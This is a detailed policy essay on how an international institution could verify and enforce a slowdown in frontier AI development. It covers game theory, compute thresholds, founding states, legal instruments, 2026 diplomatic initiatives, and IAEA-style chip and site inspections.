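# How to design an international body to govern frontier AI during a slowdown

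## What an international AI body would have to do

An international body for frontier AI would let governments jointly limit how fast the technology advances. No such body exists. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, do that work. The published proposals borrow from older institutions: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member governments fund and run together; and Gavi, a public-private partnership that gets vaccines to poorer countries.

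Some of the demand for such a body now comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They worry that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, though the company concedes that lines of code overstate the real gain. It also reports that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk,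 if developers used the time to make the systems safe. A slowdown is an agreed limit on development that gives them this time.

### Why developers who would rather slow down still race

The problem is usually called the prisoner's dilemma, and its details determine what the body has to do. In the example below, the two developers, A and B, can be companies or countries. The numbers are invented and show how much each developer likes an outcome, with A's score first.

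| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B both prefer slowing together to racing together. But A scores higher by racing whatever B does, getting 4 rather than 3 if B slows and 2 rather than 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 2.

Now suppose each developer fears the technology enough to rate winning alone at only 2.5. Slowing together is then the best outcome for both, but A will still race unless it is more than two-thirds sure that B will slow. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer lacks only confidence that the other will slow, and a good enough inspector can provide it.

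Public statements don't show for certain which of the two games the real developers are playing. Anthropic's position looks like the assurance game. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* reproduces a passage in which the company expects that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", reported in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), looks like the prisoner's dilemma with a prize well above 4. Such statements are easy to make, and no government can be sure how a rival really values the outcomes, so the body has to work even if the game is the prisoner's dilemma.

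In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection works by making secret racing worth less on average than honest slowing. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p*, and everyone then goes back to racing. Cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which drops below the 3 for honest slowing once *p* passes one half. If the payoff for undetected cheating is 12 instead of 4, *p* has to pass 0.9. Punishment can make up for some of that detection. If it lowers a caught cheater's payoff to −6, a *p* above one half is enough again. This assumes that inspectors find the project before it produces the forbidden system, because deterrence may be of little use afterwards.

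A country that slows down alone would fail for the same reason. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think that if the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pact elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These figures are rough, and the researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long global halt. But better figures would probably not make a unilateral pause workable.

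The table may also overstate the value of mutual restraint. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A government that feared a market crash more than it feared AI might score slowing together below 2. It would then prefer to race even if inspectors could verify that every other country had slowed down.

### What inspectors could count

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Thousands of specialised AI chips in a data centre carry out these operations.

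Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for anything above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. Such a limit is enforceable because breaking it quickly takes a lot of hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second under good conditions, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would keep one chip busy for about 32 years. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could hold outside monitored facilities under the draft agreement, would need two years, and a thousand would need less than twelve days. Sixteen H100s alone cost around $500,000 in 2025. The chips come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity, so they leave sales records and power bills.

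Research ideas leave no such trail, and they matter nearly as much. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without asking anyone. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow more capable models over time. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. They point out that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to cover. That may be right, but interviews are a much weaker check than counting chips.

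Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and colleagues call verification practical, while Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". These claims seem to conflict, but they are probably about different things. A warehouse full of chips is hard to hide, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an outsider looking at the building cannot tell which.

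### A halt or a supervised continuation

People who call for a slowdown want different things. Scher and colleagues want a halt in which existing models stay in use but nobody trains more capable ones, possibly for decades. Amodei wants development to continue at a slower pace, with outside evaluators confirming that companies have spent enough time on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

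A halt and a supervised continuation require very different bodies. A halt needs only inspectors, because the rule is the same for everyone and nobody has to choose who may build the next system. A supervised continuation needs a developer, which could be a set of licensed companies or a project that governments own jointly. It also needs someone to judge whether the next step is safe enough, which is much harder than checking whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

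A halt only postpones these problems. Scher and colleagues list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the halt they propose. Governments that agree to a halt should expect to argue about the developer eventually.

### Four jobs and three designs

The body would have to verify the limits, decide what development continues and who does it, respond to violations, and keep the non-leading states in the agreement, meaning nearly every state except the United States and China. Keeping these states in matters because a state outside the agreement can buy chips, host data centres and hire researchers whose work is no longer allowed elsewhere.

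One organisation does not have to do all four. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international institutions might perform, with separate entries for monitoring compliance, developing frontier AI and distributing access to it. None of the eight is a response to a state that breaks the rules, and much of what follows has the same gap.

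An inspectorate checks that states and companies keep the limits and builds no AI itself. Under a halt, there is little to decide beyond this verification. One way to strengthen an inspectorate is to let only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices import chips in large numbers, as the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes in a plan summarized in Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024). That gives states a reason to join, though a weaker one for a state that can make its own chips or already has plenty. An inspectorate can report a violation, but governments have to act on the report. It also leaves the chips where they are, so a state that decides to break the limits openly can do so fast. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this worry about their own plan.

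A joint project is a single development effort under several governments. Belfield's "CERN for AI" would centralise the training of frontier models in one facility. This settles who builds them, and it addresses the race more directly than inspection can, since members who share the result have less to gain from beating each other to it. But a joint project cannot detect a member's secret programme elsewhere, so Belfield pairs it with an inspectorate. It also does nothing for states that are not among its owners, unless the owners decide to share. Finally, it puts the world's most valuable model weights in one place, and the owners have to agree on who controls them.

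Benefit-sharing aims to keep non-leading states in the agreement by giving them access to AI, computing power, money or ownership in return for joining and complying. Ho and colleagues suggest that shared access could reward participation in a governance regime, but they flag the idea as speculative and see two obstacles. First, systems that are useful for chemistry or software are also useful for weapons, which limits what the body can safely share. Second, many of the states that stand to gain most lack the infrastructure and training to use the technology. Benefit-sharing does not verify compliance or determine who develops AI. It can help the body respond to violations if the benefit can be withdrawn, as with access to a model running in someone else's data centre, but not if states have a copy of the weights.

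### Five tests

No single design covers all the work, so any serious proposal will combine several, and these combinations need to be judged by the same tests. The five tests below sometimes conflict. Inspectors with freer access catch more cheating but are harder for the United States and China to accept. Including more founding states gives more of them a say but makes the negotiations longer.

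1. Does it detect cheating? A design passes only if detection comes within the breakout time, the time between a state's decision to break the limits and its having the forbidden system.

2. Does it remove the incentive to race? Inspection lowers the odds of winning in secret, and sharing the results shrinks the prize. A design that does neither depends on goodwill.

3. Will the United States and China accept it? Nearly all frontier development happens in these two countries, so a limit without either is not much of a limit. The bar is high at the moment: Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

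4. Do other states have reason to accept it? Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring nearly everyone along through influence and benefits, and through sanctions where those fail. States that had no part in setting the rules may see it differently.

5. Can it start in time? Anthropic's figures have the best models managing 12-hour tasks in early 2026. If the four-month doubling continued, a body that took three years to set up would open nine doublings later, when the figure would be about 6,100 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. Nobody should trust a straight line that far out. But the treaty regimes that Anthropic looks back to took decades to build, and even a much slower trend would outrun that.

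## Choosing the founding states and the legal basis

Each additional founding state leaves one fewer outside the international body, where it could undermine the body by training systems that members have agreed not to train. But it also gives one more government the chance to delay the body's start or block it by withholding a vote or ratification it needs.

The treaty should require ratification only from the founding states it can't do without, because each additional required ratification makes it less likely to take effect. If each founder had a 90% chance of ratifying, a treaty that needed every founder would take effect 81% of the time with two founders, 35% with ten, and about 1% with 44. The 90% is invented, and governments don't decide independently of each other, but a real treaty has had this problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 specific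 states. It opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed it but did not ratify it.

### Three founding groups

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to agree first and other countries to join later, so only two governments can block the deal. The researchers guess that other countries are a couple of years behind, which would give the two powers about that long to recruit them. Chip suppliers are the outsiders best placed to undermine the deal. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Suppliers could sell to a third country, but few would want to defy both the United States and China.

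However, these two governments have the most to lose from a slowdown, and the body cannot exist if either refuses to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that verification might leak sensitive information. Even if the plan succeeds, the two founders could later agree to loosen the limits, and no other state could stop them. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, object that a small, unrepresentative group in rich countries now makes choices about AI that affect everyone. A two-state core would move those choices from companies to officials, who would still be a small group.

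In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought proposed a different core, a US-led group of democracies and chip-supplying states. This group wouldn't need China's consent, but the United States could block it. The Netherlands or Japan could also block it to a lesser degree, because the group would need their equipment. Many of the likely members are already allies, and together they would control most of the hardware that frontier training depends on.

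China is the obvious state to undermine this group from outside. Scher and colleagues guess that the coalition leads China by six months. If so, and the coalition stops completely while China carries on, China catches up in six months. If the coalition continues at half speed instead, China catches up in a year, during which the coalition makes six months' worth of progress. In both cases the coalition gains six months for safety work, and no other speed would gain it more.

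Chip controls could change this. If they held Chinese developers to half speed, the coalition could also run at half speed and keep its lead indefinitely. The design therefore depends on how strictly the members control chips, and their controls are currently not very strict. VOA notes that Washington has licensed some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 processors. TechCentral describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as approaching frontier-class capabilities. Beijing might also see the coalition as an attempt to win the race rather than slow it, and spend more on catching up.

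Universal membership through the United Nations would include every state, at least on paper. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give the main reason for it, which is that a risk all of humanity bears calls for a decision process that represents all of humanity. But if negotiators work by consensus, a single state can block such a body. India blocked the test-ban treaty this way at the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, and the treaty's supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly instead.

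Majority voting prevents a single state from blocking a treaty, but the states whose participation matters most can still decline to join. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty could easily end up binding everyone except the two countries that build frontier systems. A commentary in UN Today ranks the UN as the hardest route and calls a comprehensive treaty unrealistic, arguing that verification is "close to impossible". This overstates the difficulty for large training runs, though it is fair for research ideas. The commentary favors a coalition of major powers that starts with shared thresholds and incident reports and builds from there.

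These groups can follow one another. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety rules first and extend them to every state later. But the order matters. A US–China core can invite the chip suppliers later without changing its purpose. If a US-led coalition forms first and later invites China, China would have to accept rules it did not write from a group whose chip controls targeted it. So the US–China core looks like the better start if both governments agree to it. If they don't, the US-led group is probably the best remaining option, but without much stricter chip controls it would gain months rather than years.

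### Five legal routes

The founders also need a legal instrument, and each one hands a veto to different people.

| Route | What it requires | Who can veto it |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Ratification by each founder; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present | 34 of 100 senators; any state whose ratification the text makes a condition |
| Framework convention with later protocols | Ratification of the convention, then of each protocol | The same people, at every stage |
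| Executive agreement | The consent of the leaders who sign it | Any of those leaders, and later their successors |
| Security Council resolution | Nine votes out of fifteen | The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France |
| Extension of an existing body | Usually a change to its charter; at the IAEA, two-thirds of members must approve the change and then ratify it | Slightly more than a third of the members |

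A new treaty would be the most formal legal basis for the body, but it may be less durable than it looks. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and follows the party leadership, so most of the uncertainty about ratification is in the United States.

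The treaty would also have to let the body change the training-compute threshold for regulation itself, because no parliament will ratify amendments as often as the threshold would need revising. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the published proposals and find thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Because better algorithms erode any fixed limit, one draft treaty in the review has its members meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and other researchers want a revision every couple of months. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement, which lets its members update technical annexes without ratifying them again.

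A framework convention splits the negotiation up. States first agree on objectives, principles and a procedure, and then negotiate separate protocols that contain the actual commitments. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that the convention itself create little more than a regular conference of its members, and that the founders leave other institutions to the protocols so that they can sign sooner. The first protocol would cover public safety and sort AI systems into four tiers by risk:

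- Systems with negligible risk need no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence, which national regulators could issue under common standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory may build and run systems in the third tier, where the risk is tolerable but racing would make it worse.
- Nobody may build systems with unacceptable risk until safety methods improve.

The last two tiers would slow development, but neither would exist until states ratify the protocol, and they may never do so. The United States, for example, ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the binding limits. Separate protocols would also let the leading states adopt the one on safety and neglect the one on sharing benefits, so other states would be wise to insist that the two take effect together.

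An executive agreement is the fastest way for the United States to join, because the president can conclude it without the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, but Donald Trump then left it, Joe Biden rejoined it and Trump left again. An executive agreement must also rely on powers the president already has. Those powers can be broad. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two new Anthropic models under export controls within days of their launch, and according to TechCentral the company had to disable both worldwide for two weeks. But that order controlled access to finished models. Forbidding an American company to train a new one in the United States would probably require an act of Congress.

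The Security Council can require every UN member to act. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could impose similar obligations for large training runs within days. But the United States and China both hold vetoes, so the council can't impose anything on them that they haven't already accepted. The two powers would therefore have to agree on a slowdown first. A resolution could then extend their agreement to the other 191 members, provided that Russia, Britain and France don't veto it.

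Extending the IAEA would avoid the need to create a new body, but the agency's statute is about atomic energy, and amending it takes two rounds of two-thirds approval, which is not much easier than a new treaty. Scholefield and colleagues would build instead on the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. Their proposed treaty would give an international network of these institutes the authority to pause development when audits find an unacceptable risk. The institutes already have staff and testing methods, but their tests may not provide good enough evidence to justify a pause. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A company ordered to pause because of such tests would probably dispute them.

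The quickest workable combination is probably an executive agreement between the United States and China, a Security Council resolution that extends it to all other states, and later a treaty. This depends first on the two presidents and soon after on Britain, France and Russia, each of which could veto the resolution.

### What governments have agreed to discuss

The most direct government request for an institution came on 21 September 2026 from President Alexander Stubb of Finland, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and their co-signatories. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross "capability thresholds". It also asks companies for mandatory testing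 before deployment, and governments for shared reports of serious incidents.

The word "explore" commits the signatories to little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The list doesn't match any of the three founding groups. It includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Japan or South Korea, which are also important chip suppliers.

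The two organisers differ slightly on where the work should happen. Støre likened the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. Stubb told *Politico* that he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but he left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not stop the initiative, as reported in InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre thinks the G7 and G20 groups of large economies could be more focused forums. According to the same report, the organisers chose not to call for a slowdown or a pause. Støre came closest when he said that frontier development must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of it, in a statement in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

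Leaders from 31 countries joined a follow-up meeting online, which Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates to 28 October. The result was modest. Cotidianul reports that experts from interested states will study safer use of AI and discuss possible international mechanisms.

Austria used the meeting to launch a bid for a UN AI centre in Vienna, where the IAEA already has its headquarters. Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* names Geneva as the strongest rival and says UN members still disagree about whether to create a new body or expand existing ones. The Austrian foreign ministry plans to negotiate the centre's mandate, structure and financing in 2027. The contest over the host city suggests that governments take the idea seriously, but it has started before anyone has settled what the centre may do.

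The Security Council, which has the legal power to move faster, met on AI on 23 September and heard briefings from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November cited that session as part of the groundwork for their declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Macron's meeting had a more useful guest list than the Finnish–Norwegian call. The participants included the leaders of Britain, Japan, Canada and the Netherlands, the US Treasury secretary, and executives from seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). ABC Color does not list China among them.

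The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository for non-sensitive test results, and better warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways of interrupting their models. This is the closest the declaration comes to a mechanism for stopping AI, but each developer would control its own. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Libnanews also reports that Britain wants to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That flexibility would make it harder for inspectors to apply one limit everywhere.

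The United States and China have begun to talk separately. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

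Ahead of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, spread good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the direct channel, according to Mint. He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

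None of these aims would limit development. An incident channel could still be the start of a US–China core, because it gets officials used to telling each other about failures, but this could take years. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles until 1972.

Trump explicitly opposes slowing AI. In remarks quoted by VOA, he rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology and called it "almost completely good", though he added that it needs watching. China's position is less clear. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recorded in 2024 that Beijing supported a UN-led process to create an international AI institution, which suggests that it objects less than Washington to such a body. But Beijing could support an institution and still refuse to let it limit Chinese companies.

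### Which bodies could order a slowdown

Two frontier AI companies have been bolder than these governments. In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible. About a week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports both statements. The following month Altman called in the *Financial Times* for a US-led international forum, which would have the same difficulty with China as the US-led coalition.

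In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a narrower standards body, funded by AI companies and authorised by the US government. It would be modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States.

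The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral. Amodei agreed with its direction but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration.

Both designs could keep a model off the American market. But Hassabis's body would test a model only after its developer had trained it, when the developer could already use it internally, including to build the next one. If AI is speeding up AI research, a test at release comes too late to slow progress much. A slowdown needs a decision before training begins. Hassabis also wants his standards to cover frontier models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how a body based in Washington would get Chinese developers to submit theirs.

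A testing body might still acquire stronger powers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, said in TechCentral that two older international standards bodies, the Financial Action Task Force (which fights money laundering) and the Basel committee on banking, worked because ignoring their rules carried real penalties. Neither body rests on a treaty. The equivalent penalty for AI could be the loss of chip supplies or of access to major markets, so a small group that controls those things could enforce standards on others without waiting for a UN vote. Enforcing them on the group's own most powerful member would be much harder.

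On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, which they want made public eventually. They also want developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) adds that the signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems. Strict containment would slow some projects as a side effect, but the proposed body would have no authority over how capable the next model may be.

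The Finnish–Norwegian institution would come closer, because it could call states together when a model crosses a threshold. But if those states can't agree, the September wording lets the developer continue. Cass-Beggs and colleagues reverse this default in their safety protocol, which bars states from allowing a system that poses an unacceptable risk unless the international community has authorised it. Deadlock then keeps the system from being built. For governments that want a slowdown, that clause matters more than whether the institution is based in Vienna or Geneva. It is also the clause that the United States and China are likely to resist most.

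## Setting up an inspectorate on the model of the IAEA

A rule against unauthorised AI systems works only if somebody can tell when a developer is building one. The IAEA has faced a similar task since 1957. Its safeguards combine declarations, measurements and inspections, and plans for an AI inspectorate draw heavily on them.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards start with a state declaring to the agency what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how its facilities are laid out. The state then keeps this declaration up to date. Under the original rules, a state normally had to send the design of a new facility 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Under the current rules, the design is due as soon as the state decides to build, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Early notice gives inspectors time to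 plan where to put their cameras and instruments.

Inspectors then check the declaration by measuring the material. They seal containers so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit, and cameras record the site between visits. Scher and colleagues quote agency figures of more than 23,000 seals, 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors. The accounts can be very precise. The IAEA put Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg as of the day in June 2025 when Israel began attacking its nuclear sites. But this precision depends on an unbroken record, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors lose access, as they did at the damaged sites, they have to rebuild the inventory from new reports and measurements.

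Inspectors cannot find an undeclared plant by counting declared material. To look for such plants, the IAEA relies on the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. This work is slow. The model protocol dates from 1997. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states that had both full safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. An AI inspectorate would not have decades to reach such conclusions.

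How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly the material could be made into a bomb. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. Its deadline for detecting the loss of that amount is one month for highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing. This method of setting deadlines is probably the part of the nuclear system that carries over best to AI.

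The agency does all this with a small budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. Member states have frozen the total in nominal terms, although the agency expects more work. It employs roughly 2,500 people, around 300 of them inspectors. According to the IAEA, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Together, these figures work out to about eleven days in the field and €130,000 of verification spending per location per year. The verification budget would have bought around 6,000 H100 chips in 2025, a small fraction of the number in the largest AI data centres.

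However, the IAEA does comparatively little in the United States and China, the two countries an AI inspectorate would need to inspect most closely. Full safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France accept inspection voluntarily, and the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities there.

For those two, the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors stand at the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh large vehicles that left and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factories. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. These treaties show that rival powers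 can accept foreign inspectors on their soil, but the inspectors counted missiles and never had to monitor what a missile was doing from hour to hour.

### From finding chips to interviewing researchers

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues turns safeguards into five tasks. The first is to find existing chips. Each state has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate them and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Governments can search distributors' sales records, look for unexplained power use and require owners to report their chips.

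How easily inspectors can find a cluster of chips depends on its size. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult, yet their rule covers every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. That seems right, since a thousand hidden chips can do the same work however many others exist. It is their reply to critics who would skip the search because new chips will soon outnumber the old ones.

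New chips are easier to track because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC is one bottleneck, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Monitoring would begin at the factory and follow each chip through packaging, testing and sale to its installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a state could not report good chips as scrap and move them elsewhere. The weakest point is probably China's growing domestic chip industry, which depends less on the foreign companies that inspectors could watch most easily.

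States would then gather their clusters into declared sites. A large data centre could usually stay where it is, in private hands. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within twelve hours. Gathering the chips also makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement, but a government that fears an attack may see that as a reason to spread its chips out.

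Inspectors would have continuous access to each site. They could use cameras and measure power use and network traffic. They could also ask operators to declare what the chips are running, then rerun some of that work to see whether the results match. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The developer would have to show both inspectors all its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

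The last task is to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they are employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. But few people would reveal a secret state project with an official from that state in the room. The draft therefore adds confidential channels for whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum. Interviews alone would probably be better at exposing research that a company hides from its government than secret research by the government itself.

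### Who finds the hidden sites

A Coalition Technical Body would run this system. It would have a director-general and separate divisions for tracking chips, checking their use, controlling research and collecting information. The United States and China could each veto its decisions. The body would set the inspection methods and receive the declarations, but member states would do much of the monitoring.

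The body would rely mainly on members' intelligence agencies to find hidden sites. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody has ever given an international organisation its own full intelligence service, and that the United States and China would spy on each other's AI projects anyway. Each country would verify compliance independently, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it collected, unfiltered. The IAEA also depends on members' intelligence. Satellite images and documents from member states helped it investigate undeclared enrichment in Iran, and intelligence prompted its demand for a special inspection in North Korea.

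The arrangement suits the United States and China, since each has good reason to look for the other's violations, but it offers other states much less. Brazil or India would have to open its data centres to a body that forwards the findings to Washington and Beijing, and might have no way to check the evidence if either power accused it of cheating. The two powers would also have little reason to report a violation that both were willing to tolerate.

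Inspectors could carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, up to twenty times a year, and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours. But each visit needs the consent of every state on the governing council. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, sets similar limits on training but has a more independent inspectorate. Its agency would monitor the chips itself and would not share information about a declared training run unless it found a violation. A majority of a fifteen-member council could approve a challenge inspection. Most states would find this arrangement easier to accept, but the agency would have trouble finding hidden sites without national intelligence.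 It should probably divide the work as the IAEA does, with its own staff inspecting declared sites and members supplying leads on undeclared ones.

### Which checks are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the methods. It is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the code and data its developer claims, and that it has the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, they must confirm that known data centres are not using spare capacity for anything else and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper describes six methods, which it calls layers, and argues that each could eventually verify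 compliance on its own, so that a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Method | How it works | Readiness in mid-2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip logs what it runs | Some versions are common, but reliable verification needs research and perhaps new chips | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
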